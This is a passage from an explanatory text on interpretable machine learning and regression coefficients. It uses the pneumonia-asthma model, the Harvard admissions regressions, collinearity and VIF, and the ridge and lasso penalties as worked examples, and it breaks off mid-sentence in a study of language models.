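The asthma problem was about twenty years old when Caruana and colleagues returned to it. In the 1990s, researchers tried several methods of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. On one dataset, a neural network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. But a system that learned if-then rules had learned one in which asthma lowered the risk of death, and the researchers assumed that the network had learned this too.

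The researchers knew ways to correct the network for asthma, but they worried that it might contain other such patterns that nobody could see. For instance, if pregnant women also received extra care, the network might recommend sending them home. The project went ahead only with models that people could read, such as logistic regression. Logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but the researchers could see the coefficient and change it.

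The additive model of 2015 found the same pattern. Reading its terms one by one also turned up things that the original project had missed:

- Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care.
- The heart-rate graph had an odd shape, which led the researchers to discover that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. The records gave 91% of patients a heart rate of 0, meaning normal or not measured.
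- Patients with no recorded result on a certain blood test had a lower risk, probably because doctors don't order the test for people who look well.

The asthma term showed only that the model lowered the predicted risk for patients with asthma. To see the danger, someone had to know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, that the hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and that other hospitals might use the score to decide whom to admit.

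Readers need outside knowledge to spot a wrong term, so they are more likely to miss an error that looks plausible. A doctor notices a term that contradicts medical knowledge. But if hospitals treated the oldest patients more aggressively, for example, the age curve would still rise, only too slowly, and probably nobody would question it.

Caruana and colleagues suggest two edits: delete the asthma term, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Either one stops the model from lowering a patient's risk because the asthma box is ticked, and does so without touching the other 55 terms. That is a real advantage over a neural network, but the edits leave several problems:

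- Deleting the term gives a patient with asthma the same risk as an otherwise identical patient without it, which is still too low if asthma is dangerous. Redrawing the term requires a number for the risk under ordinary care, and the records can hardly supply one, because so few of these patients received ordinary care.
- Other terms may carry part of the same pattern. Many people with asthma also wheeze or have chronic lung disease, and the good results of intensive care may have lowered those terms too. Removing asthma from the data and refitting could make this worse, since the other inputs would then absorb more of the effect.
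- The usual test can't confirm the repair. The held-back patients received the same aggressive care, so a safer model could well score worse on them.

Anyone editing the model should therefore also check the related terms and get evidence from outside the records before choosing a new value. Being able to edit a part is still very useful, as long as nobody assumes the edited model has learned the effect of asthma.

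### Do linear models need engineered inputs to compete?

Pneumonia was a favourable case for readable models. The additive model with pairs had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, which average many decision trees. But Lipton argued in 2016 that linear models often need heavily engineered inputs to perform comparably to deep networks, and so lose decomposability, while the networks use raw inputs that people understand.

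His evidence came from *Modeling Missing Data in Clinical Time Series with RNNs* (2016), in which Lipton, Kale and Wetzel predicted 128 diagnoses from 13 measurements, such as heart rate and blood glucose, taken during 10,401 stays in a children's intensive care unit. The table gives the AUC over all diagnoses together. Predicting each diagnosis at its overall frequency scored 0.713.

| Model | Inputs | AUC |
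|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 936 hourly values and missing-value markers | 0.824 |
| Logistic regression | 1,040 engineered inputs | 0.847 |
| Feed-forward neural network | 1,040 engineered inputs | 0.867 |
| Recurrent neural network | The hourly sequence with missing-value markers | 0.873 |

Feature engineering made the linear model's inputs less readable and closed a little under half of the performance gap between logistic regression and the recurrent network. It turned each of the 13 measurements into 80 inputs, including the first value, the last value, the difference between the two, the average, the maximum and the slope, over the whole stay and over three parts of it. A doctor can understand most of these inputs individually, but their coefficients are hard to interpret individually, because nobody can raise a patient's last heart rate while the first value and the difference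 between them stay the same. Lipton and colleagues also used the variability of the missing-value markers, which is highest when a measurement is missing exactly half of the time, and it's hard to explain a coefficient on that intuitively.

More recent comparisons support part of the claim. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. On the 137 with a numerical outcome, plain linear models were among the weakest methods, while additive models with boosted trees did best. A lasso that also received powers and products of the inputs did clearly better than the plain linear models, as Lipton would expect, but it had many more terms to read. Adding only the squares and pairwise products of ten inputs, for example, produces a model with 65 terms. The expanded models' performance also dropped more than the ordinary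 lasso's when the test data differed from the training data.

On the 79 datasets with a yes-or-no outcome, Billa and colleagues found no stable ranking of methods. The boosted additive models had a slight advantage, but most methods' results overlapped, and logistic regression on the original inputs was often competitive with the other readable models. The study is less useful here because it didn't include black-box neural networks and it classed methods as decomposable by type, so the lasso with 65 terms gets the same label as one with ten.

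*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) did include deep networks in its comparison of 16 models on 51 datasets. With tuning, and with several versions of each model combined, the best networks equalled or beat boosted trees, which had long been the strongest method for tables. Linear models therefore face strong competition on tables too. But the benchmark left out data with a time order, such as the hourly hospital records where Lipton and colleagues found their gap. Someone has often already engineered the columns of a table, such as a borrower's debt ratio, so a linear model can start from inputs that are both useful and readable.

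The choice is also wider than Lipton's comparison suggests. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for tabular data, and they single out generalised additive models as a powerful option. The pneumonia study shows why these models can help. For its logistic regression, medical experts had divided age into ten ranges and split the other continuous inputs in the same way. When Caruana and colleagues gave their additive model these ranges instead of the original values, its AUC fell by about 0.01. The model's curves had captured detail that the ranges lost, while still using the patient's age itself as the input.

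## State what a coefficient says when the other inputs are held fixed

The coefficient on late payments, b₂, is the difference between the predictions for two applicants when one has one more late payment and they match on every other input. This conditional reading follows from the additive formula. Adding 1 to x₂ with the other inputs fixed turns the term b₂x₂ into b₂(x₂ + 1), so the prediction changes by b₂, whatever the values of the inputs. In logistic regression, b₂ is the change in the sum rather than in the predicted probability.

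Many readers mistake the coefficient for the marginal association, which is the relation between one input and the outcome when we ignore the other inputs. The two can differ in size and even in sign.

### Two inputs that overlap

Suppose a survey records the yearly income, yearly spending and savings of many households, and each quantity is standardised to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In this invented example, savings have a correlation of 0.6 with income and 0.3 with spending. The correlation between income and spending is 0.8.

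With one standardised input, the least-squares slope is simply the correlation. With two, the coefficients are

b₁ = (r₁ − r₁₂r₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

b₂ = (r₂ − r₁₂r₁) / (1 − r₁₂²)

where r₁ and r₂ are the inputs' correlations with the outcome and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other. For income this gives (0.6 − 0.24) / 0.36 = 1.0, and for spending (0.3 − 0.48) / 0.36 = −0.5.

Spending has a positive marginal association with savings because households that spend a lot tend to have high incomes, and households with high incomes tend to have more savings. When the model also includes income, the coefficient on spending is negative, because among households with the same income, those that spend more have lower savings.

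If the analyst drops income and refits the model, the coefficient on spending changes from −0.5 to +0.3. When spending is 1 higher, income is 0.8 higher on average. In the full model, the higher income raises the prediction by 0.8 × 1.0 = 0.8 and the higher spending lowers it by 0.5, which leaves 0.3. If the analyst drops spending instead, the coefficient on income becomes 1.0 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, which is income's correlation with savings.

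A bank that knows only what a household spends should therefore predict above-average savings for a big spender, but if it also knows the household's income, higher spending should lower its prediction.

### The part of an input that the others don't predict

By the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, a least-squares coefficient is the slope of the outcome on the part of its input that the other inputs do not predict.

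To find that part for spending, predict spending from income. The slope is 0.8, so what remains is

e = spending − 0.8 × income

A household with an income of 1 and spending of 1 has e = 0.2, so it spends 0.2 more than predicted from its income. The covariance of e with savings is 0.3 − 0.8 × 0.6 = −0.18, and the variance of e is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives −0.5, the coefficient on spending.

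The proof is short:

1. Write savings = b₁ × income + b₂ × spending + u, where u is the model's error. Least squares makes u uncorrelated with both inputs, because otherwise a small change to a coefficient would reduce the squared error.
2. Since e is a combination of the inputs, it is uncorrelated with u too. It is also uncorrelated with income, because it is what remains after income has done all the predicting it can.
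3. The covariance of e with savings therefore comes only from the spending term, and equals b₂ times the covariance of e with spending.
4. Spending is 0.8 × income + e, so its covariance with e is just the variance of e. Dividing by that variance leaves b₂.

The only difference with more inputs is that we predict spending from all the others. Here that leaves only 36% of the variance in spending unexplained. The coefficient is estimated from this fairly small remainder, so it will vary more from sample to sample.

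The proof doesn't assume that savings depend linearly on income and spending. *Interpretation of Linear Regression Coefficients under Mean Model Miss-Specification* (2014) uses the same leftover part of an input to interpret coefficients when the linear model is wrong.

### When the sign reverses

The denominator 1 − r₁₂² is always positive, so the sign of b₂ depends on r₂ − r₁₂r₁. If r₂ is positive, the coefficient is negative whenever r₁₂ × r₁ is greater than r₂. In the example, 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, which is greater than 0.3. (If r₂ is negative, the coefficient is positive whenever r₁₂ × r₁ is below r₂.)

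The next table keeps the correlations with savings at 0.6 and 0.3 and changes only the correlation between income and spending.

| Correlation between income and spending | Coefficient on income | Coefficient on spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| 0.9 | 1.74 | −1.26 |

Spending has the same marginal association with savings in every row. But a reader who sees only its coefficient could conclude that spending goes with more savings, goes with less, or is irrelevant, depending on the row.

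With two inputs, only the one with the weaker correlation with the outcome can change sign, because a reversal for the stronger one would require the two inputs to have a correlation above 1 with each other. With three or more inputs, even the strongest can reverse. An input with a marginal association of exactly zero can still get a large coefficient, and statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable.

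A surprising sign on a coefficient is not evidence of a mistake in the model. The first step is to calculate the marginal association and check whether the other inputs account for its difference from the coefficient.

### A sentence for reporting a coefficient

Most misreadings come from leaving out part of the comparison. This template includes all of it:

*Among [population], the model predicts [amount and unit] more (or less) [outcome] for a case with [amount and unit] more [input] than another case with the same [other inputs].*

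To fill in the sentence for the households, we need the original units. Suppose the standard deviation is $30,000 for income and $15,000 for both spending and savings. The coefficients are then +0.50 dollars of savings per dollar of income and −0.50 per dollar of spending. The sentence becomes: "Among the households in this survey, the model predicts $500 less in savings for a household that spends $1,000 a year more than another with the same income."

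The template compares two cases and uses the words "the model predicts" because "if you spend $1,000 more, you will have $500 less" is a causal claim that needs further support. If there are too many other inputs to list, a writer can name the ones that overlap most with the input being described and say where to find the rest.

The unit should be a difference the reader cares about. Westreich and Greenland (2013), in *The Table 2 Fallacy*, use decades of age and packs of cigarettes a day, because years and single cigarettes can make the coefficients on interaction terms look tiny even when effects vary a lot. If the model has interaction terms, the sentence should also give the values at which the other inputs are fixed. In a model where HIV interacts with age and smoking, the coefficient on HIV applies to non-smokers aged zero. Westreich and Greenland subtract 40 from everyone's age so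 that the coefficient applies to non-smokers aged 40.

For a logistic regression, the statement should describe the change in odds as a factor rather than an amount, as in "the model gives odds of default 1.65 times as high". It should also include the predicted probabilities before and after the change for a typical case.

### What standardising changes

Analysts often standardise inputs to compare the coefficients of inputs measured in different units. With ordinary least squares, this multiplies each coefficient by the standard deviation of its input and leaves every prediction the same. Standardising the outcome as well divides every coefficient by the standard deviation of the outcome.

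In the household model, the dollar coefficients are 0.50 for income and −0.50 for spending, so an extra dollar of either changes the prediction by the same amount. The standardised coefficients are 1.0 and −0.5, which makes income look twice as important, but only because incomes vary twice as much as spending in this survey. In a town where incomes and spending varied equally, the same dollar formula would have standardised coefficients of equal size.

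The spread should count if the input that "matters most" is the one that accounts for more of the differences between households' predictions, but it can mislead if we want to explain one prediction. Suppose a credit model adds 2 to the sum for a past bankruptcy, which 1% of applicants have, and 0.8 for renting, which 50% do. The standard deviations of these inputs are about 0.1 and 0.5, so the standardised coefficients are about 0.2 and 0.4. Renting ranks higher, but for an applicant who rents and has been bankrupt, the bankruptcy adds 2.5 times as much to the sum.

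Someone deciding what to change also needs to know how hard each change would be, which the coefficients don't measure. For example, she may find it much easier to cut her spending by $1,000 than to earn $1,000 more.

Standardising also doesn't remove the overlap between inputs. The standardised coefficient on spending is −0.5 with income in the model and +0.3 without it. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* recommends commonality analysis, which divides the variance a model explains into a part unique to each input and a part they share. Income and spending together explain 45% of the variance in savings. Income alone explains 36% and spending alone 9%, so the unique parts are 36% and 9% and the shared part is zero, even though income and spending have a correlation of 0.8. The division is correct, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the inputs don't overlap, and it doesn't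 show that the coefficient on spending is negative.

### "Held fixed" may describe nobody

According to *Are Linear Regression Models White Box and Interpretable?* (2024), inputs in real applications usually change together, so the classic interpretation of a coefficient is unrealistic. *On relationship between regression models and interpretation of multiple regression coefficients* (2012) argues that the coefficients of a multiple regression are meaningful only if the inputs are statistically independent.

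That objection is too strong. If the inputs were independent, each coefficient would equal the marginal slope, and we could get it by fitting a separate line for each input. Multiple regression is useful because it can separate overlapping inputs, as it did for income and spending. But the objection holds for readers who expect a coefficient to describe what usually happens. A dietitian using the age coefficient in the Mifflin–St Jeor equation might tell a patient that her estimate will fall by 50 kcal over the next ten years. If she also gains 5 kg, the equation adds 50 kcal and her estimate stays the same.

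An analyst can check how far the comparison is from real cases. Among households with the same income, the standard deviation of spending is $9,000, or 0.6 of the overall standard deviation. If spending follows a bell curve, about 5% of average-income households spend at least $15,000 more than average, but only about 1 in 2,300 spends at least $30,000 more. The formula still gives a prediction for a household that spends $30,000 more, but hardly any data support it. A safer report would use a difference of $9,000, for which the model predicts $4,500 less in savings.

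Sometimes the other inputs can't be held fixed, as with the overlapping counts of hospital stays. Age and age squared, for example, change together. With 0.10 × age − 0.001 × age², going from 40 to 41 adds 0.10 − 0.081 = 0.019, and going from 60 to 61 subtracts 0.021. The analyst should report changes like these instead of explaining the two coefficients.

### A different list of inputs gives a different coefficient

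The weight on vaccination can change sign in the flu example from *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. An invented sample illustrates how this happens. It has 1,000 older people, most of them vaccinated, and 1,000 younger people, most of them not.

| | Vaccinated people who caught flu | Unvaccinated people who caught flu |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 80 of 800 (10%) | 30 of 200 (15%) |
| Younger | 4 of 200 (2%) | 32 of 800 (4%) |
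| Everyone | 84 of 1,000 (8.4%) | 62 of 1,000 (6.2%) |

In a linear regression with vaccination as the only input, the coefficient on vaccination is +2.2 percentage points. Adding age group as an input changes it to −3.5. A clinic that knows only who had the vaccine should expect more flu among the vaccinated, since they are mostly old. Someone deciding whether to have the vaccine should compare people of the same age.

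The coefficient of −3.5 is an average of −5 for older people and −2 for younger ones, so it doesn't describe either group. Kunievsky (2025), in *Linear Regression in a Nonlinear World*, shows that a coefficient is a weighted average of the slopes in the data as long as the input has a linear relationship with the other inputs. The weights depend on how much the input varies once the others are fixed. If half of the younger people had been vaccinated, with the same risks as before, the younger group would get more weight and the coefficient would be −3.2, even though the vaccine would work just as well.

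Kunievsky finds that the coefficient is biased relative to that average when the relationship between the inputs is curved. Suppose the very young and the very old have a high risk of some illness and visit the doctor often, but people of the same age have the same risk however often they go. A linear model can fit only a straight line to age. The number of visits follows the curve of risk by age better than that line does, so it gets a positive coefficient. Replacing the line for age with a curve would solve this.

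Adding inputs doesn't always bring the coefficient closer to what the reader wants to know. If the flu model also included antibody levels, which the vaccine raises, the coefficient on vaccination would describe the difference between vaccinated and unvaccinated people with the same antibody levels. It could be close to zero even if the vaccine works very well.

### The Table 2 fallacy

In medical papers, Table 2 often lists the coefficients of a regression, with the exposure of interest in the first row and the control variables below it. Westreich and Greenland coined the term "Table 2 fallacy" for the mistake of reading all the rows the same way.

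In the household model, suppose higher income causes both higher spending and higher savings, spending reduces savings, and no other factor affects more than one of the three. The coefficient of −0.50 on spending is then its full causal effect, because the model holds income fixed and nothing else affects both spending and savings. The coefficient of +0.50 on income is also causal, but it is the effect of an extra dollar of income when spending does not change. Each extra dollar of income actually raises spending by 40 cents, which lowers savings by 20 cents. The full effect of a dollar of income is therefore 30 cents, which is the coefficient on income in the model that leaves out spending. Someone who reads both coefficients as full effects will tell a household that a $1,000 raise will add $500 to its savings, when the right answer is $300.

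Westreich and Greenland give the example of a logistic regression of stroke on HIV infection, smoking and age. They assume that age affects smoking, that both affect the chance of HIV infection, and that all three affect the risk of stroke. The coefficient on HIV then gives its total effect. The coefficient on smoking leaves out smoking's effect through HIV, and the coefficient on age leaves out age's effects through smoking and HIV. To isolate this remaining effect of age in practice, someone would have to keep people's smoking constant as they grew older, which would be unethical for smokers who could quit.

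An unmeasured factor can bias the coefficients of the control variables without biasing the main one. Suppose stress makes people smoke more and also raises their risk of stroke, but has no other link to HIV. Holding smoking and age fixed still removes the confounding from the HIV coefficient, but the smoking and age coefficients each include some of the effect of stress. Age is affected because, if age and stress both increase smoking, then of two people who smoke equally, the younger is more likely to be stressed. That stress raises the younger person's risk of stroke, so age looks less dangerous than it is. The analyst can't fix this by dropping smoking from the model, because the HIV coefficient would then be confounded.

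Westreich and Greenland suggest printing only the coefficient on the main exposure and naming the controls in a footnote, or fitting a separate model for each input whose total effect readers want. These are good rules for a research paper about one exposure, but they don't suit a lender or hospital that has promised to show its whole formula. It can print every coefficient, but it should label the list as a description of how the model calculates and give a causal reading only for inputs where it can defend one.

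*Revisiting the Table 2 fallacy* illustrates the fallacy with nearly three million births in California and says it remains common in published work. In *Table 2 Fallacy*, a talk to statisticians, Tennant (2020) connected it to algorithms in the subtitle, "why interpretation needs more than transparency".

### The Harvard coefficients

The −0.418 from Harvard's research office is one of many coefficients that analysts have calculated for Asian American applicants. In the lawsuit, two economists were the experts, Peter Arcidiacono for the plaintiffs, Students for Fair Admissions, and David Card for Harvard. Both used logistic regression on the same admissions records but chose different inputs.

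Arcidiacono, Kinsler and Ransom (2022), in *Asian American Discrimination in Harvard Admissions*, show how the coefficient for Asian American applicants, with white applicants as the baseline, changes as they add inputs. The data exclude recruited athletes, children of alumni or staff, and applicants with connections to donors.

| Inputs in the model | Coefficient for Asian American applicants |
|---|---|
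| Race and other demographic inputs | +0.057 |
| The same, plus academic record | −0.434 |
| The same, plus interactions of race and gender with other inputs | −0.565 |
| The same, plus high school and neighbourhood | −0.378 |
| The same, plus Harvard's ratings, except the overall and personal ones | −0.466 |
| The same, plus the personal rating | −0.330 |

The first two rows show a sign reversal like the one for spending. Harvard admitted 5.13% of these Asian American applicants and 4.89% of the white ones, so there was hardly any marginal association. But the Asian American applicants had stronger academic records, and stronger records were associated with admission. Asian American applicants were admitted less often than white applicants with similar records.

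From the third row on, the coefficient applies only to men whom Harvard hadn't labelled disadvantaged, because the model includes interactions. The gap was smaller for women.

Adding an input to a logistic model can also change the other coefficients when the inputs don't overlap. Suppose an advantage multiplies the odds of success by 4 in two equally large groups, raising the probability from 20% to 50% in one and from 50% to 80% in the other. Averaged over both groups, the probability rises from 35% to 65%, which multiplies the odds by only about 3.4. Leaving the group out of the model therefore lowers the coefficient from 1.39 to 1.24, even if the advantage is equally common in both groups. Harvard's ratings predict admission very well, so adding them could have moved the race coefficient away from zero for this reason alone. Changes in probability are easier to compare across models.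 In the model with the coefficient of −0.466, being Asian American lowers the predicted chance of admission by 1.02 percentage points on average, from a base of about 5%. Adding the personal rating reduces this to 0.54 points.

The personal rating, Harvard's score for qualities such as likeability, courage and kindness, was at the centre of the dispute. Arcidiacono and colleagues leave it out because they believe the applicant's race influenced it. If they are right, including it hides part of the effect of race, just as including antibody levels hides part of the effect of a vaccine. In his rebuttal report, filed in *Students for Fair Admissions, Inc. v. President and Fellows of Harvard College*, Card calls the rating an important factor in admissions and says that leaving it out "is not justified". If the rating measures real differences between applicants, a model without it attributes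 those differences to race.

The U.S. District Court (2019) listed four other differences between the experts' preferred models. Arcidiacono let the effect of race depend on whether an applicant was disadvantaged. He excluded athletes, children of alumni and the other special groups, combined six years of data into one model, and left out parents' occupation, the applicant's intended career and whether staff had interviewed the applicant. Card's model also gave a negative coefficient, but it wasn't statistically significant.

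The judge found both approaches defensible. She relied on Card's model with Arcidiacono's interaction between race and disadvantage, and considered versions with and without the personal rating. The coefficient was slightly negative in both, but statistically significant only without the rating. She thought that teachers' recommendations and other differences between applicants probably explained most of the gap in personal ratings, and that bias among admissions officers might explain some of it.

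The coefficient also depended on which applicants were included. In *Rebuttal Expert Report*, Arcidiacono (2018) removed the special groups from Card's version with combined years. Adding the interaction, dropping the personal rating or dropping parents' occupation was then enough by itself to make the negative coefficient significant. The court preferred to keep the special groups in because they made up about 30% of the students Harvard admitted.

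Filling in the template for the coefficient of −0.466 makes the disagreement easier to see: "Among male applicants to the classes of 2014 to 2019 who were not disadvantaged and not in a special group, the model gives an Asian American applicant 37% lower odds of admission than a white applicant with the same academic record, background, school and ratings, not counting the personal and overall ratings." Card could accept that sentence as a correct description of the model and still deny that it shows discrimination, because he would want the personal rating held fixed too.

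A regression cannot determine what belongs on that list. Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's the Point of Parity?*, argues that the central question in the Harvard case was what counts as discrimination, not what evidence would prove it. The Supreme Court ruled against Harvard in 2023. According to *The Disparate Impacts of College Admissions Policies on Asian American Applicants* (2023), it held that the university had engaged in unconstitutional racial balancing. Whether the coefficient should be −0.466 or −0.330 is a separate question.

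## Check whether the coefficients are stable

In the household model, the coefficient on spending depends on the 36% of the variance in spending that income doesn't predict. If another survey of similar households could easily have given a very different coefficient, we can learn little from ours about how households save. The risk is greatest when the inputs are collinear, meaning they have a strong linear dependence on each other.

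### The variance inflation factor

The effect of overlap on a coefficient's variance takes four steps to derive:

1. The coefficient is the slope of the outcome on e, the part of the input that the other inputs don't predict.
2. Each outcome also contains an error that the inputs don't explain. If the errors are independent and have variance σ², a slope fitted to n cases has a variance of σ² / (n × variance of e).
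3. Let R² be the share of the input's variance that the other inputs predict. For a standardised input, the variance of e is 1 − R².
4. The variance of the coefficient is therefore (σ² / n) × 1 / (1 − R²).

The last factor, 1 / (1 − R²), is the variance inflation factor (VIF). It equals 1 for an input that the others don't predict at all, and grows without limit as R² approaches 1. The derivation treats the inputs as fixed, but they also change from sample to sample, which can add variance. Sharma and colleagues show that the coefficient's total variance is at least the variance in step 4 averaged over the inputs that different samples might contain.

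With two inputs, R² is the square of their correlation. Income and spending have a correlation of 0.8, so each has a VIF of 1 / (1 − 0.64) = 2.8. In a survey of 400 households, the coefficient of −0.50 on spending would have a standard error of about 0.06. At a correlation of 0.99, the VIF is 50, and the standard error would be 0.26 if the unexplained variance stayed the same. The survey would then need about 7,200 households to bring the standard error back to 0.06.

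### Different weights, almost the same predictions

Collinearity affects predictions much less than it affects coefficients. Suppose a model predicts blood pressure from a person's body weight this month and last month, both standardised, with a correlation of 0.99. Coefficients of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, −1) give similar predictions for most people, although the first pair uses only this month's weight, the second uses only last month's, and the third doubles this month's and subtracts last month's.

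The predictions from (1, 0) differ from those of either alternative by the gap between the two inputs. The variance of that gap is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.99 = 0.02, so its standard deviation is about 0.14, compared with 1 for the predictions from (1, 0). An analyst therefore needs a lot of data to find out which of the three models fits best, but the choice matters little to someone who only wants predictions.

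The predictions agree only while the inputs move together. If a faulty scale had added one standard deviation to everyone's weight last month, the predictions from (1, 0) would stay the same, those from (0, 1) would rise by 1, and those from (2, −1) would fall by 1.

### Superconductors and glassy liquids

In *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* (June 2026), Sharma and colleagues tested how much collinearity interferes with reading the coefficients in two physics datasets. One contains 21,263 superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance below a critical temperature. The model predicts that temperature from 81 inputs: the number of elements in the material, plus ten summary statistics (the mean, the geometric mean, the range and so on) for each of eight properties of those elements, such as atomic mass.

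The other dataset contains 40,000 particles from simulations of a glass-forming liquid. The model uses 60 inputs to predict how far each particle moves. Each input is the average of one of six local quantities, such as density or energy, over one of ten distances.

The researchers fitted ordinary least squares to 500 bootstrap samples (random samples drawn with replacement from the data). With ten cases per input, the standard deviation of a coefficient across the fits was often at least as large as its average. Someone with only one such sample could have got the wrong sign for a coefficient.

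They then repeated the exercise with 200 cases per input. The averages hardly changed, but the spread shrank a lot. The models predicted well and showed no sign of overfitting, with an R² of 0.738 in training and 0.735 in testing for the superconductors, and 0.741 and 0.739 for the liquid.

The coefficients were still hard to read. The mean and the geometric mean of atomic mass are nearly duplicates and correlate with the critical temperature in the same direction, but their coefficients had opposite signs. In the liquid, the coefficients of averages over neighbouring distances alternated in sign. The weighted mean of atomic radius had one of the largest coefficients, although its VIF was around 10,000, meaning the other 80 inputs predict 99.99% of its variance.

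### Where the opposite signs come from

Sharma and colleagues explain both problems with eigenmodes, which are combinations of the inputs that have no correlation with each other. Two standardised inputs have two eigenmodes, their sum and their difference. The blood pressure model shows how they work, if we suppose that blood pressure has a correlation of 0.50 with this month's weight and 0.48 with last month's:

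1. Find how much each combination varies. Once both are divided by √2, the sum has a variance of 1.99 and the difference has a variance of 0.01.
2. Fit the outcome to each combination. A slope is a covariance divided by a variance, so for the difference, least squares divides by 0.01 and makes a tiny covariance 100 times larger.
3. Convert the slopes back into coefficients. The sum contributes 0.25 to both. The difference contributes +1 to this month's weight and −1 to last month's.
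4. Add the contributions. The coefficients are 1.25 and −0.75.

When many inputs are similar, the combinations of them that vary least have weights that zigzag between positive and negative. Sharma and colleagues plotted the eigenmodes of both datasets and found that the zigzag became stronger as the variance fell.

Dividing by the same small number has two effects, and more data removes only one of them. In samples of 100 people, the coefficients in the blood pressure model fluctuate. Each has a standard error of about 0.6, so the coefficient on last month's weight would be positive in about one sample in nine. With 10,000 people, the standard error is 0.06, and practically every sample gives one large positive coefficient and one large negative one. Sharma and colleagues call this pattern oscillation. It comes from a small but real difference between the two correlations, so it remains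 in larger samples.

They consider oscillating coefficients physically inconsistent, because similar inputs ought to have similar effects. I think this goes too far as a general rule. The blood pressure formula can also be written as

0.49 × this month's weight + 0.75 × (this month's weight − last month's weight)

which makes perfect sense if people who have just gained weight have higher blood pressure. The opposite signs for atomic mass may have a similar explanation, since the gap between a mean and a geometric mean grows as the masses become more unequal. What a reader can't do is take the −0.75 alone and conclude that heavy people have low blood pressure.

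Rewriting the formula also exposes a weakness of the VIF: it can drop even though we know no more than before. This month's weight and the recent gain are almost uncorrelated, so both have a VIF of about 1, compared with 50 before. But the coefficient on the gain has the same standard error as the −0.75 did, because weight changes so little in a month.

### What ridge regression changes

Ridge regression discourages large coefficients by minimising

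mean squared error + α(b₁² + b₂² + … + bₚ²)

where the analyst chooses the penalty α. For each eigenmode, the fit now divides by the variance plus α. A penalty of 0.1 barely affects the sum in the blood pressure model, but for the difference it replaces division by 0.01 with division by 0.11. The coefficients become 0.33 and 0.14, and R² falls only from 0.26 to 0.24.

The same penalty greatly reduced the fluctuation in both physics datasets and removed most of the oscillation. Sharma and colleagues also prove that a version of the VIF adapted to ridge regression can't exceed 1/(4α) when the inputs are standardised. A penalty of 0.025 is therefore enough to keep it at or below 10, a common threshold for severe collinearity.

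However, ridge regression can also change a sign that was never unstable. Here is what it does to the household model:

| Penalty α | Coefficient on income | Coefficient on spending | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −0.50 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.74 | −0.26 | 0.42 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.36 |
| 0.6 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.27 |

The coefficient on spending reaches zero at a penalty of 0.6 and is positive at larger penalties. When the penalty α is very large, each coefficient is close to its input's correlation with the outcome, divided by α. Ridge regression therefore moves the coefficients from conditional associations towards marginal ones, and a reader who doesn't know the penalty can't tell how far they have moved.

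In the household model, the loss of accuracy shows that the penalty is too strong, but often there is no such sign. Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability of linear regression models of glassy dynamics*, fitted ridge regressions with 276 inputs. As they varied the penalty over several orders of magnitude, the coefficients changed chaotically while accuracy stayed nearly the same. The penalty is usually chosen by the best test score, but when the scores are this close, they give little reason to prefer one set of coefficients to another.

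*Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (Bensmail, 2025) found the same problem in cancer research. The study used logistic regressions with a ridge penalty to distinguish tumours from normal tissue by the activity of 1,000 genes. It fitted 10,000 models, one for each combination of 100 penalty strengths and 100 splits of the patients into training and test groups. Models with strong and weak penalties differed by only 0.21 percentage points in average accuracy, but they ranked different genes highest. The gene HMGCS2 was in the top 50 in 73 of the 100 splits under strong penalties and in none under weak ones. For another gene, CCK, the counts were 2 and 87.

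Many researchers average the rankings from several penalties, hoping for a more robust list. In Bensmail's simulations of this practice, the averaged list most resembled the model near the middle of the range of penalties the researcher chose. HMGCS2 appeared in none of 50 lists made with a conventional range.

### What the lasso changes

The lasso makes a model shorter, but it can pick almost arbitrarily between correlated inputs. Its penalty depends on the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which is 1 for (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1) alike. If two inputs are nearly identical, all three fit about equally well too, so a tiny difference in the data settles which input stays. (The ridge penalty uses squares, which add up to 1, 0.5 and 1, so it favours an even split.)

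With correlations of 0.50 and 0.48, a moderate lasso penalty keeps this month's weight and drops last month's. If another sample gives 0.48 and 0.50, the lasso drops this month's weight instead. Someone who sees only the final model may conclude that the dropped input is unrelated to blood pressure.

The lasso does not reliably remove duplicates either. In the 2025 study of glassy dynamics, Sharma and colleagues used the lasso to obtain short models, several of which contained two inputs with a correlation of 0.99. They also tried the elastic net, which combines the ridge and lasso penalties, but the pure lasso predicted best for a given number of inputs. The short models were also less accurate than the full one. Predictions from the ten-input model had a correlation of 0.74 with the true values, compared with 0.88 for the full set of inputs.

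### A low VIF doesn't rule out a reversed sign

The VIF depends only on the inputs, while the sign of a coefficient also depends on how each input relates to the outcome. Income and spending have a VIF of just 2.8, yet the coefficient on spending has the opposite sign to spending's marginal association with the outcome.

The overlap can be even smaller. In *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models*, Houghton, Zhou and Pluth (2026) asked whether language models store phrases such as "pick up" as single units. They trained a classifier to recognise "up" from a model's internal activity, then applied it to phrases made of a verb and "up". A lower score meant that "up" looked less like the ordinary word, which they took as a sign that the model stored the phrase whole. They then regressed the scores on how frequent the phrase is and how predictable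 "up" is after the verb.

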